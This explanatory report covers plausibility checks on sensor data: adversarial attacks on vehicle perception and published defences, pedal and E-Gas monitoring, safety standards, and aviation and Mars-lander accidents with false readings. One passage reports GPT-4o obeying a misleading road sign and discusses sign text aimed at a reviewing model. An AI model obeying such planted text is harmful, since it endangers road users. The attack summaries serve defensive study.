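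A cross-check fails completely if one object misleads both sensors. Cao and colleagues designed their 2021 attack to do this. According to Yu and colleagues, it alters the shape of traffic cones. A printed pattern changes only an object's colours, which have little effect on lidar, but a changed shape affects both the camera image and the way laser pulses return. The attacker deliberately produces a common-cause error. If both sensors miss the cone, both indicate a clear road, and neither rule in the table helps.

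The experiment contradicts the assumption that an attacker would need two separate, carefully timed attacks to defeat two sensors. A radar or a third sensor would help only if the altered shape did not also affect it. An earlier detection, a map of the roadworks or a report from another car would provide evidence that does not depend on the shape of this cone.

### Language models as reviewers

A vision-language model could review readings without anyone having to write a rule for each kind of street. It might receive the camera image and the reading "80" and judge whether that speed limit fits a street with front doors and a pedestrian crossing.

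In experiments by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o obeyed a misleading sign despite recognising the danger. A model reviewing another system's readings could fail in the same way, because it would read the same sign if it saw the same image. The models in those experiments chose actions instead of judging readings, so the success rates do not measure a reviewer's detection or false alarm rate. To measure these, researchers would have to show a reviewer both true and false readings, and include scenes with text aimed at the reviewer itself.

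An engineer could limit the damage by giving the reviewer only labels, distances, speeds and map data. Text on a sign could then instruct the reviewer only if the perception software passed it on. But these inputs would also leave out the front doors and other visual details that made the reviewer useful. The engineer could instead let the reviewer raise objections but never overrule another check's alarm. A sign reading "safe to proceed" could then not cancel a lidar warning, though a sign could still cause a false objection that stops the car.

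### Re-tests of published defences

The developers of a check usually choose the attacks, videos and settings for its first test. Tests by other researchers often give worse results.

Yu and colleagues re-tested PercepGuard on their own attacked videos. Its detection rate was 95.9%, close to the original result, but its false alarm rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. They give two reasons:

- Their attacks worked in some images and failed in others, which left gaps in an object's track. The object then seemed to jump, so PercepGuard sometimes took a slow cyclist for a fast vehicle.
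- The attacks also distorted the bounding boxes. PercepGuard learned to associate distorted boxes with vehicles, and then classified some unaltered pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles too.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of test, since Yu and colleagues used different videos and were comparing PercepGuard with their own system. Still, anyone who wants to use the check faces serious uncertainty about its false alarm rate, which can rise more than fourfold on new data.

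The same study re-tested two methods that try to repair the image. One, Jujutsu, copies a suspicious area into other pictures and treats it as a patch if it causes the same wrong label there. It missed 79.8% of the attacks because patches made for a particular moving object did not have the same effect elsewhere. The other, DiffPure, rebuilds the whole image with a generative model. This changed the label of almost every attacked object, but only about a quarter of the new labels were correct. The generative model was trained on smaller images than the object detector uses, and the rebuilt pictures sometimes had oddities such as extra wheels.

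#### Clothing that defeated nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined defences for systems that detect people. They suspected that earlier tests had used patches that were too small, so they tested a defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the network against patches of different sizes.

With patches of the usual size, the defended detector had an average precision of at least 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended one. When the researchers made the sides of the patch 1.5 times as long, more than doubling its area, the defence no longer gave any significant benefit against an attacker who knew about it, but average precision stayed above 60% against larger patches that the attacker had not adapted to the defence.

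People do not normally carry large boards, so the researchers printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers instead. They designed the pattern to fool several defended detectors at once. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The undefended detector failed to find the person in 96% of the images, and each of the nine defended versions failed in more than 64%.

These rates are per image. The detector still found the person in up to about 35% of images, depending on the defence, so tracking software that keeps earlier detections would have had further chances to detect them. The test also had only two wearers, so it provides little evidence of how the clothes would work on people of other builds.

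The nine defences either filter suspicious areas and signals or make the detector more resistant to attack. None of them compares a reading with the object's movement or with another sensor, so the result does not directly apply to PercepGuard or PhySense. Those two checks would not have helped against this attack, because the clothes hide the person.

#### Why the original results were better

The original tests often restricted attacks in ways that a real attacker could ignore. Jujutsu's method relied on the patch working on any object, and many patch defences had been tested only against small patches. The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters too, as Zheng and colleagues also found in their 2025 comparison of patch defences.

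PercepGuard's detection rate also depends on how much of the image an attacker can change. When Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could change more than half of the image, the detection rate against informed attackers fell to 42%. With the two speeds as extra inputs, the rate against such a projector was 97% in the simulator, because the projector could not change the car's own speed.

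## Engineering rules for plausibility checks

PercepGuard's false alarm rate is hard to predict for a particular car. An accelerator pedal is much easier to check, because two sensors can measure the same position and should always give equal readings.

### The accelerator pedal

In most modern cars, no cable connects the pedal to the engine. Sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, and a computer converts the reading into torque, the turning force that drives the wheels. A false reading could make the car accelerate by itself.

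The 2026 rules of Formula Student, a competition in which students design and race cars, specify a complete check:

- At least two separate sensors measure the pedal's position, from 0% (released) to 100% (fully pressed).
- Their readings are implausible if they differ by more than ten percentage points.
- The difference may last up to 100 milliseconds.
- After that, the car must immediately cut the power to its motors or, if it has a combustion engine, to the electronic throttle. Springs then close the throttle.

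The 2021 rules of Formula SAE, a similar competition, set the same two limits in *Accelerator Pedal Position Sensor*. A team that wants to allow a larger difference must justify it, and the organisers may refuse.

Consider a hypothetical pedal with two sensors. Sensor A's voltage rises from 2 to 4 volts as the driver presses the pedal, and sensor B's rises from 1 to 2 volts. The computer calculates the position p from each voltage:

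p = V_A / 2 − 1 and p = V_B − 1

The driver holds the pedal at 20%, so the voltages are 2.4 and 1.2. Then a fault in sensor A makes its reading climb by one percentage point every 10 milliseconds.

| Time | Voltage of A | Reading of A | Reading of B | Difference | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2.4 V | 20% | 20% | 0 points | passes |
| 50 ms | 2.5 V | 25% | 20% | 5 points | passes |
| 100 ms | 2.6 V | 30% | 20% | 10 points | passes, at the limit |
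| 150 ms | 2.7 V | 35% | 20% | 15 points | implausible for 50 ms |
| 200 ms | 2.8 V | 40% | 20% | 20 points | cuts the power |

If the computer uses sensor A to set the torque, the car is responding to a pedal position of 40% by the time the power goes off. For an error that grows at a steady rate r, with an allowed difference d and an allowed duration t, the error at that moment is

d + r · t

Here that is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 points. Loosening either limit makes it larger:

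| Allowed difference | Allowed duration | Power off after | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 ms | 200 ms | 20 points |
| 20 points | 100 ms | 300 ms | 30 points |
| 10 points | 500 ms | 600 ms | 60 points |

The allowed difference also determines which steady errors the check never detects. A sensor that always reads 9 points too high passes under the racing rules, and one that reads 19 points too high would pass if the limit were 20. The allowed duration matters most for sudden errors. If sensor A's reading jumps to 100% and the car accelerates at 10 m/s², the car gains about 4 km/h in 100 milliseconds and 18 km/h in 500 milliseconds.

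Stricter limits would cut the power in cars that have no fault. If two good sensors disagreed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, they would differ by more than 10 points in about one reading in 1,200, but by more than 5 points in almost one in ten. The allowed duration prevents brief disagreements, such as those caused by electrical interference, from stopping the car. A third sensor also helps, because Formula Student lets a team use any two sensors that agree and ignore the other.

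### Errors that both sensors share

The two sensors use different voltages so that the check can detect a short circuit between their signal wires. If the wires touch, both carry the same voltage. At 1.6 volts, for instance, sensor A would read −20% and sensor B 60%. With two identical sensors, the readings would agree and the check would pass them.

But the computer measures both signals against the same reference voltage, so an error in the reference affects both. If every voltage appears 10% too high, 2.4 and 1.2 volts become 2.64 and 1.32, and both sensors read 32% instead of 20%. The check passes this common-cause error, just as the power grid's residual test passed three meter readings that were all doubled. In *Electronic Throttle Control*, a study for the manufacturer Siemens, Mauser and Thurner (1999) name a faulty reference voltage as the most likely cause of a common error in the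 circuits that digitise the signals.

Sensors with opposite slopes would expose the wrong reference. Suppose one sensor's voltage rises from 1 to 4 volts while the other's falls from 4 to 1. At 20%, the same 10% error would make them read about 25% and 9%, more than ten points apart. However, a short circuit between their wires could bring both to 2.5 volts, making both sensors read 50%. Formula Student rules out such pairs by requiring voltage curves that never cross, while Formula SAE accepts them in pedals from a car manufacturer.

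If the accelerator pedal jams, both sensors correctly report its position even though the driver has lifted their foot. Formula Student therefore requires a separate check against the brakes. If an electric car brakes hard while its motors receive at least 5 kilowatts for more than 500 milliseconds, a circuit shuts down the car's drive system. This circuit must be standalone and non-programmable, so a software error cannot disable it.

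### The three levels of E-Gas

A computer may calculate the wrong torque even when the pedal reading is correct. A working group of German carmakers developed a monitoring concept called E-Gas (electronic accelerator) to deal with this. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, by the engineer nvdungx, describes its three levels.

Level 1 is the function itself. It reads the pedal, compares the sensors and calculates the torque, say 40 newton metres at a pedal position of 20%.

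Level 2 checks Level 1's torque request with a separate calculation. It calculates from the same pedal position that the motor should deliver at most 50 newton metres. If a software error makes Level 1 request 200, Level 2 detects the excess and reduces the torque or cuts the power.

Level 3 checks the computer that runs both calculations, because a damaged memory cell could corrupt them in the same way. A separate monitoring chip regularly sends the computer questions with known answers. If an answer is wrong or late, the chip can switch off the power independently of the computer. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, call this a "quizzer". *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a similar test for self-driving cars, in which one controller gives another inputs that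 imitate a driving situation and compares its response with the expected one.

E-Gas also calls for simple monitors. The car should test its emergency shut-off paths during every driving cycle, since a broken switch might otherwise go unnoticed until the car needs it. The concept distinguishes an assumed defect from a confirmed one. In the pedal example, the defect counts as assumed for the first 100 milliseconds of disagreement and as confirmed after that. An engineer can define a mild response to an assumed defect, such as not letting the torque rise, and a stronger response to a confirmed one.

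Mauser and Thurner calculated how much such monitoring helps. They divided an electronic throttle system into 40 parts with 72 ways to fail and compared four designs. Much less than 1% of single faults led to a "runaway", meaning unwanted high engine power. In the safest design, two processors each received both pedal signals through their own converters, and one processor also checked the other's torque calculation. The only kind of single fault that could still cause a runaway in this design was a false torque request from another system in the car, such as the automatic transmission. The throttle computer could not recognise these requests as false. The study is a manufacturer's calculation, not a record of failures on the road, and it assumes that the software has no errors.

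This gap matters in the street case, where a cruise control system accepts the camera's reading of 80 and requests more torque from the engine computer. Level 1 calculates the torque correctly, Level 2 confirms it, and Level 3 finds no fault in the computer, so the car speeds up. Under E-Gas, the system that sends a request is responsible for its content. The engine computer checks only whether the message arrived intact and on time.

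Becker and colleagues propose that the engine computer also check the content of requests, including for false commands from intruders. But accelerating from 30 to 80 km/h is ordinary for a car, so the request would still look plausible. The system that reads the sign has the evidence needed to check that speed, such as the map.

### Diagnostic coverage

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, measures how well checks detect hardware faults. Its measure, diagnostic coverage, is the share of a part's failure rate that the checks detect or control:

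coverage = detected failure rate / total failure rate

Engineers count failures in FIT, the number expected in a billion operating hours. The following values for a pair of pedal sensors are invented.

| Failure | Rate in FIT | Share detected | Detected rate in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire or short circuit | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Reading stuck at one value | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Slow drift | 15 | 80% | 12 |
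| Wrong reference voltage for both sensors | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 89% | 89 |

The check's coverage is 89%. The standard's guidance sets low, medium and high coverage at 60%, 90% and 99%, so this check falls just short of medium. In a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, these sensors would fail about 40 times a year, and the check would miss four or five of those failures.

*Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals* (Granig, Hammerschmidt and Zangl, 2017) shows how to calculate the coverage of a check that compares two sensors. The calculation starts from the probability distributions of typical failures and includes the drift caused by temperature and age. Drift makes working sensors disagree more, so an engineer may have to allow a larger difference between them, which would let more faults pass.

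#### Why the figure does not apply to attacks

Coverage is a weighted average. With wᵢ for the share of all failures that are of kind i, and dᵢ for the share of that kind that the check detects,

coverage = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ

The weights are based on how often parts fail by accident. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard's hardware analysis treats faults as infrequent and random. An attacker, however, would choose an error that the check misses. If the attacker can falsify the reference voltage, the weight of that row in the table rises from 5% to 100%, and the detection rate falls from 89% to zero.

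The two aims can therefore require different improvements. Detecting all slow drift would raise the coverage to 92% without hindering this attacker, while detecting every wrong reference voltage would raise it to 94% and also stop the attack. Even then, an attacker who controls both signals could make them agree on a false position, a case the table leaves out because it lists only accidental errors.

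A high coverage figure also applies only to the hardware. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) describes chips with the highest degree of coverage for every part that runs the software, so that random faults do not disturb it. Such a chip would run the sign-recognition model without error, but the model would still misclassify the stickered sign.

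Random hardware failures follow a probability distribution, but systematic failures, such as design errors, are hard to express as probabilities (*SISSA*, 2024). The vehicle security standard ISO 21434 instead expresses risk in terms of how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do (*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, 2022). For the pedal, a security engineer would ask what access, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs to falsify both signals. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argues that a case for a system's safety is incomplete without such an analysis.

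### Choosing a fallback response

Each common response to a failed plausibility check is safe only under certain conditions. For example, cutting the power suits a racing car on a closed track but could be dangerous on a level crossing.

| Response | Safe if | Example where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | the value was correct and cannot change much in the meantime | holding a pedal position of 60% while the driver lifts their foot |
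| Use another source | it does not share the error | a second camera that sees the same sticker |
| Limit the power | the car can still get out of danger | a car that is overtaking |
| Stop | the place is safe and following traffic can react | a motorway lane |
| Hand over to a person | the person is alert and has enough information and time | a driver who is asleep |

#### Holding a value or changing the source

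How long a car can safely hold a value depends on how fast the true value can change. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² while holding its last speed reading, the reading is wrong by about 3 km/h after a tenth of a second and by 58 km/h after two seconds. A speed limit can stay the same for kilometres, so a car can hold the last limit for much longer, unless that limit came from a false sign.

Another source may be a sensor, a map or a separate controller. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a system normally uses a high-performance controller and switches to a safety controller when it approaches an unsafe state. The switch helps only if the safety controller doesn't rely on the same false reading. Aircraft and spacecraft accidents have shown that backups can fail for the same reason as the systems they replace.

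#### Limiting power and stopping

Mauser and Thurner describe four modes of increasing severity. In the mildest, the redundant parts compensate for the fault and the car drives normally. In the second, the car still responds to the pedal but with less torque, which gives the driver time to react. In the third, the engine only idles slightly faster than usual, which keeps the heating and power steering working and may still let the car creep along. The last mode stops the car. The designers wanted to keep the engine running as long as possible because losing the heating is dangerous in very cold regions. E-Gas likewise permits an engine stop only if no other controllable response remains.

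Becker and colleagues base the response on how much redundancy is left. If one of two redundant parts fails, the car should enter a safe state and show an amber warning. If both fail, it should enter a different safe state and show a red one. It has to do so within the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long the fault can last before it becomes dangerous. The time the check spends confirming a fault counts towards this interval, which is another reason to keep the allowed duration short.

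Formula Student defines the safe state of a driverless racing car as standing still with the brakes on. The car must start to slow down within 200 milliseconds of a shutdown and then brake at more than 10 m/s² on a dry track. The brakes use mechanically stored energy, so they work even if the car loses electrical power. From 72 km/h, a car that just meets these limits stops in about 24 metres. On a public road, vehicles behind may need more distance to stop, and an attacker could trigger the check on purpose to force a stop.

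#### Handing over to a person

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. If the driver needs that long to look up and understand the situation, the car must be able to drive safely for at least five seconds after the check flags a reading. A handover therefore needs to be combined with another response that covers those seconds. A specific warning, such as "speed limit uncertain", would also help more than a general alarm, because the driver would know to look for the next sign.

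### Standards for learned perception and deception

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a working camera and computer can misread a sign without malfunctioning in the standard's sense. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the standard as limited for self-driving cars because it does not account for components that misinterpret their surroundings.

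ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system that is working as designed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by cause. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262. Environmental effects, such as dirt on a radar's cover or misleading reflections, fall under ISO 21448 because they expose the limits of a working sensor. Some problems involve both standards, for example when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses.

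An engineer following ISO 21448 would look for conditions that cause the camera in the street case to misread signs, such as low sun, leaves over the sign or graffiti. They would then test how the car behaves in those conditions and, if necessary, add a map check or restrict the function. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO 21434 covers. Ordinary graffiti therefore falls under ISO 21448 and a sticker designed to fool the model falls under ISO 21434, even though the two could look much alike.

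ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on the requirements, training data, testing and in-use monitoring of AI components in road vehicles. A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limits for perception comparable to the limits of ten points and 100 milliseconds for the pedal. Such limits would be hard to set because the acceptable error depends on the object and on how the car uses the reading.

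Under specification TS 103 759 from the European standards body ETSI, a car that receives implausible messages from another vehicle can report them, with evidence, to a misbehaviour authority. The authority can compare reports about the same sender and have that sender's security certificates withdrawn, so that other vehicles no longer trust its messages. A message's digital signature proves only that the sender had valid credentials, not that the content is true. A car that has misread a speed limit sign because of a sticker might pass on the wrong limit in a correctly signed message, and withdrawing the car's certificates would not remove the sticker.

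All these ISO and ETSI documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. E-Gas has a similar status. *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) calls it a recommendation that carmakers developed to harmonise their solutions. The racing rules bind only the teams that enter the competition. Becker and colleagues list 202 safety requirements in a report published by the US regulator NHTSA, but these are examples and have no legal force.

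### Binding law

The United States has a binding safety standard for accelerator controls, including requirements for the throttle's return to idle, but has been slow to update it for electronic throttles. The regulator, NHTSA, proposed changes in 2002 but withdrew them because the test procedures needed more research, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed to cover electronic throttle failures more fully and to require brakes that override the accelerator, but these changes would bind carmakers only if NHTSA adopted them.

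In the European Union, UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new cars. Manufacturers must identify and manage threats throughout a vehicle's life, but the regulation does not require a specific plausibility check for camera readings.

The EU's AI Act addresses deception of models more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate.

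These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components within that system. From December 2027, the Act would therefore directly require a face recognition gate that counts as high-risk to resist adversarial examples, while any such requirement for a car's sign-recognition camera depends on future vehicle rules.

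## Accident investigations in which false readings passed

The false readings in the following accidents came from a violent parachute opening, a computer fault, frozen water and faulty sensors, not from attacks. The accidents are still useful evidence about checks because investigators could use recorded data to work out what each check did in a complete system. They do not show how often checks fail, because investigators rarely write reports about flights on which a check worked.

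### Schiaparelli's altitude below ground

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its gyroscopes measured how fast it was rotating, and its software added up these rates to work out which way it was pointing. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than the gyroscopes could measure.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's findings, reports that the sensor unit then signalled that it was saturated, meaning that the rotation had exceeded its range. While the signal lasted, the software treated the lander as rotating steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The calculated direction was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

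The designers believed that the signal would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had tested this. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, the calculated direction would change by about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds and by 150 degrees in a full second. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the signal had been as short as the designers believed.

The error then spread to the altitude. A radar measured the distance to the ground, and the software converted it roughly like this:

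altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

For a lander hanging straight down, the angle is close to zero and its cosine is close to 1. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. Nothing on board checked whether this altitude was plausible. A simple range limit would have flagged it, because a lander in the air cannot be below the ground.

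#### The radar check that worked

Another check did detect the problem. It compared the changes in speed and altitude measured by the radar with those calculated from the motion sensors, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar.

The designers had also assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault. The radar was working correctly, but the software combined its distances with the false direction.

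| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander drops its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s (540 km/h) |

The thrusters stopped early because the software switched them off once the lander's calculated energy was low enough. Per kilogram, this energy is

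g · h + v² / 2

with g for Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²), h for altitude and v for speed. An altitude of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,300 joules. Even at the speed of the final impact, the second term would add only 11,250, so the total would still be negative.

The inquiry recommended several plausibility checks for future landers:

- The calculated direction must be possible. An upside-down radar would point at the sky, so the echoes from the ground already contradicted the false direction.
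- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second.
- The downward acceleration cannot exceed gravity during the final descent.
- The measurements should fit the timeline calculated before the flight.

A flag alone would not have landed the craft, so the inquiry also called for backup modes, in which the software could, for example, use the radar to work out the lander's tilt. Tolker-Nielsen also reports that the project gave up redundant electronics during development because it was short of money. Pressure to meet the launch date then encouraged shortcuts in the design of fault handling.

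### Qantas Flight 72 and the 1.2-second gap

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet (about 11,300 metres) when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, mostly because the movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling.

The false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight-control computers lower the nose. Three units on the aircraft supplied this angle, and one was sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the unit probably labelled the value of one measurement as another. The investigators could not determine what triggered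 the fault.

#### How the filter worked

Each flight-control computer read the three values 25 times a second and processed them as follows:

1. It compared each value with the median, the middle one of the three. If a value differed from the median by more than a set threshold for longer than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, it normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast this average could change.
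3. If sensor 1 or 2 exceeded the threshold, the computer held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took one new average without comparing the sensors and without limiting the change.
5. It then returned to step 2.

A single short spike had no effect, because the computer held the old value until the spike was over. A long error also had no effect, because the computer rejected the unit after one second. But two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart could pass. The first started the holding period but was too short for the computer to reject the unit, and the second was present when the computer took its unchecked average.

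Airbus reconstructed the first nose-down movement in a simulation:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | false value | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

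The limit in step 2 normally protects against sudden false values. Here it prolonged the error by slowing the return from 26 degrees to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the computers kept commanding the nose down and the captain's control stick had no effect.

The median of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 is 2.3, so using the median would have avoided the problem. The computers used the median for most other measurements, but Airbus chose a different method for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, while sensor 1 is on the left. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two sensors on the right can give the same wrong value.

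On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and an earlier version of the filter rejected the correct data from sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second holding period, which corrected this problem but allowed a different kind of error to pass.

#### Why nobody had found the gap

In its safety assessment, Airbus considered spikes and steadily growing errors from a single unit, and concluded that the filter could handle them. It did not consider repeated spikes with this timing. The supplier's list of possible faults did not include repeated, undetected spikes either, and Airbus had seen at most a few spikes on any one flight.

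The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 4 in 100 million hours. The certification rules allowed up to 10 in 100 million hours for an event of this severity, so the design met them, though a single event is weak evidence for the true rate.

The backup computers used the same flawed filter. After the first nose-down movement, an internal comparison detected a fault in the controlling computer, and control passed to others. Less than three minutes later, another computer commanded a second, milder nose-down movement.

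Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault and then redesigned the filter. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* page, the new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second holding period. Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software by November 2009. The ATSB accepted the redesign. The manufacturer of the faulty unit also improved the unit's self-tests. In its final report, the ATSB called for research into how engineers review complex designs, because several layers of review had missed the gap.

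### XL Airways 888T and the sensors that agreed

The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France for checks before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigators, says that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet (about 9,800 metres) for the rest of the flight.

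Albright (2016), a writer on flight safety, reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at altitude. The sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible values in cruise, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The crew later tested the system that prevents the aircraft from stalling. They slowed down and waited for it to respond, but it could not, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a small angle. The display also showed minimum speeds that were too low. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots (183 km/h), at close to the correct angle, so the investigators concluded that sensor 3 was still working. The crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

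The crew were testing the system at about 3,000 feet (900 metres), although Airbus's test programme specified 14,000 feet (4,300 metres). The investigators also found that the crew had not trained for such flights. The false readings disabled the protection, and the low altitude left the crew little room to recover.

#### Why voting fails

Satcom Guru (2019), a technical blog on aircraft systems, describes the accident as a case in which two failed sensors outvoted the correct one. Suppose the true angle rises to 15 degrees while the first two sensors remain stuck:

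| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 4.2° | 3.8° | 4.0° | 4.0° |
| Slow flight | 4.2° | 3.8° | 15.0° | 4.2° |

In slow flight, the two frozen sensors are close to the median and the correct one is 10.8 degrees away from it. A majority check would therefore reject the only correct sensor, and would do so sooner with a stricter threshold.

Voting relies on sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors fails with probability q, the chance that at least two fail is about 3q² when q is small. A common cause, such as careless washing, adds its own probability c:

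P(at least two wrong) ≈ 3q² + c

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and c is 1 in 100,000. Then 3q² is 3 in 100 million, and c is more than 300 times as large. Using five sensors would make a wrong majority from independent failures far rarer, but a wash that wets most of them would be just as likely. An attacker can create this kind of agreement on purpose, as with the false meter readings in the power-grid example.

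On the XL flight, comparing two estimates of the aircraft's weight did reveal a problem. One computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, since a heavier aircraft needs a larger angle at the same speed. Another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. When the results differed, a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit screen, but the crew did not notice it. The message also did not directly indicate that the angle-of-attack sensors were stuck.

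#### The same fault in 2014

In 2014, two sensors froze on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* reports that the flight computer disregarded the correct third sensor because the other two agreed. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reports that 109 people were on board.

This time the frozen value triggered the stall protection instead of preventing it. The protection starts at a lower angle when the aircraft flies faster, and that threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees while the sensors showed 4.5. The computers therefore lowered the nose, although the wing was not close to a stall. Depending on the speed, the same frozen reading can be harmless, prevent the protection from starting or trigger it wrongly.

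According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the crew regained normal control by switching off one of the air data units, which moved the aircraft into a mode without this protection. Because the computer had already rejected the third unit, the remedy was to disable the function that relied on the false agreement between the other two.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, warned in *AD 2015-0087* (2015) that, in the worst case, pilots could not stop such a descent even by pulling the control stick fully back. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors, and to inspect others and test their heating. These measures make it less likely that two sensors will freeze together, but if that happens again, a majority vote still cannot identify the correct sensor.

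### The Boeing 737 MAX and its unused second sensor

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control function that lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees, so comparing them would have revealed the fault even with a wide tolerance.

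Boeing already compared the angle-of-attack sensors on the older 737-800, where an alert appears if they differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. On the MAX, the corresponding alert worked only in aircraft with an optional display. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, because it was not connected to MCAS.

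Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ too much. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but the software can safely stop using both because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS. The revision also limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

This remedy would not have worked for Schiaparelli, which could not land without an altitude estimate. It also would not detect two MAX sensors that were wrong by the same amount. A third sensor would help identify a single faulty one, but the XL accident shows that sensors could still agree on a false reading.

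### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these accidents fall into four groups, and an accident can belong to more than one:

| Failure | Where it occurred | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Schiaparelli's negative altitude; the single sensor used by MCAS | A range limit; a comparison with the second sensor |
| Wrong limits | The one-second and 1.2-second periods on Qantas 72 | A comparison of the sensors at the end of the holding period |
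| False agreement | The frozen sensors on XL 888T and the A321 | Evidence from a different kind of measurement |
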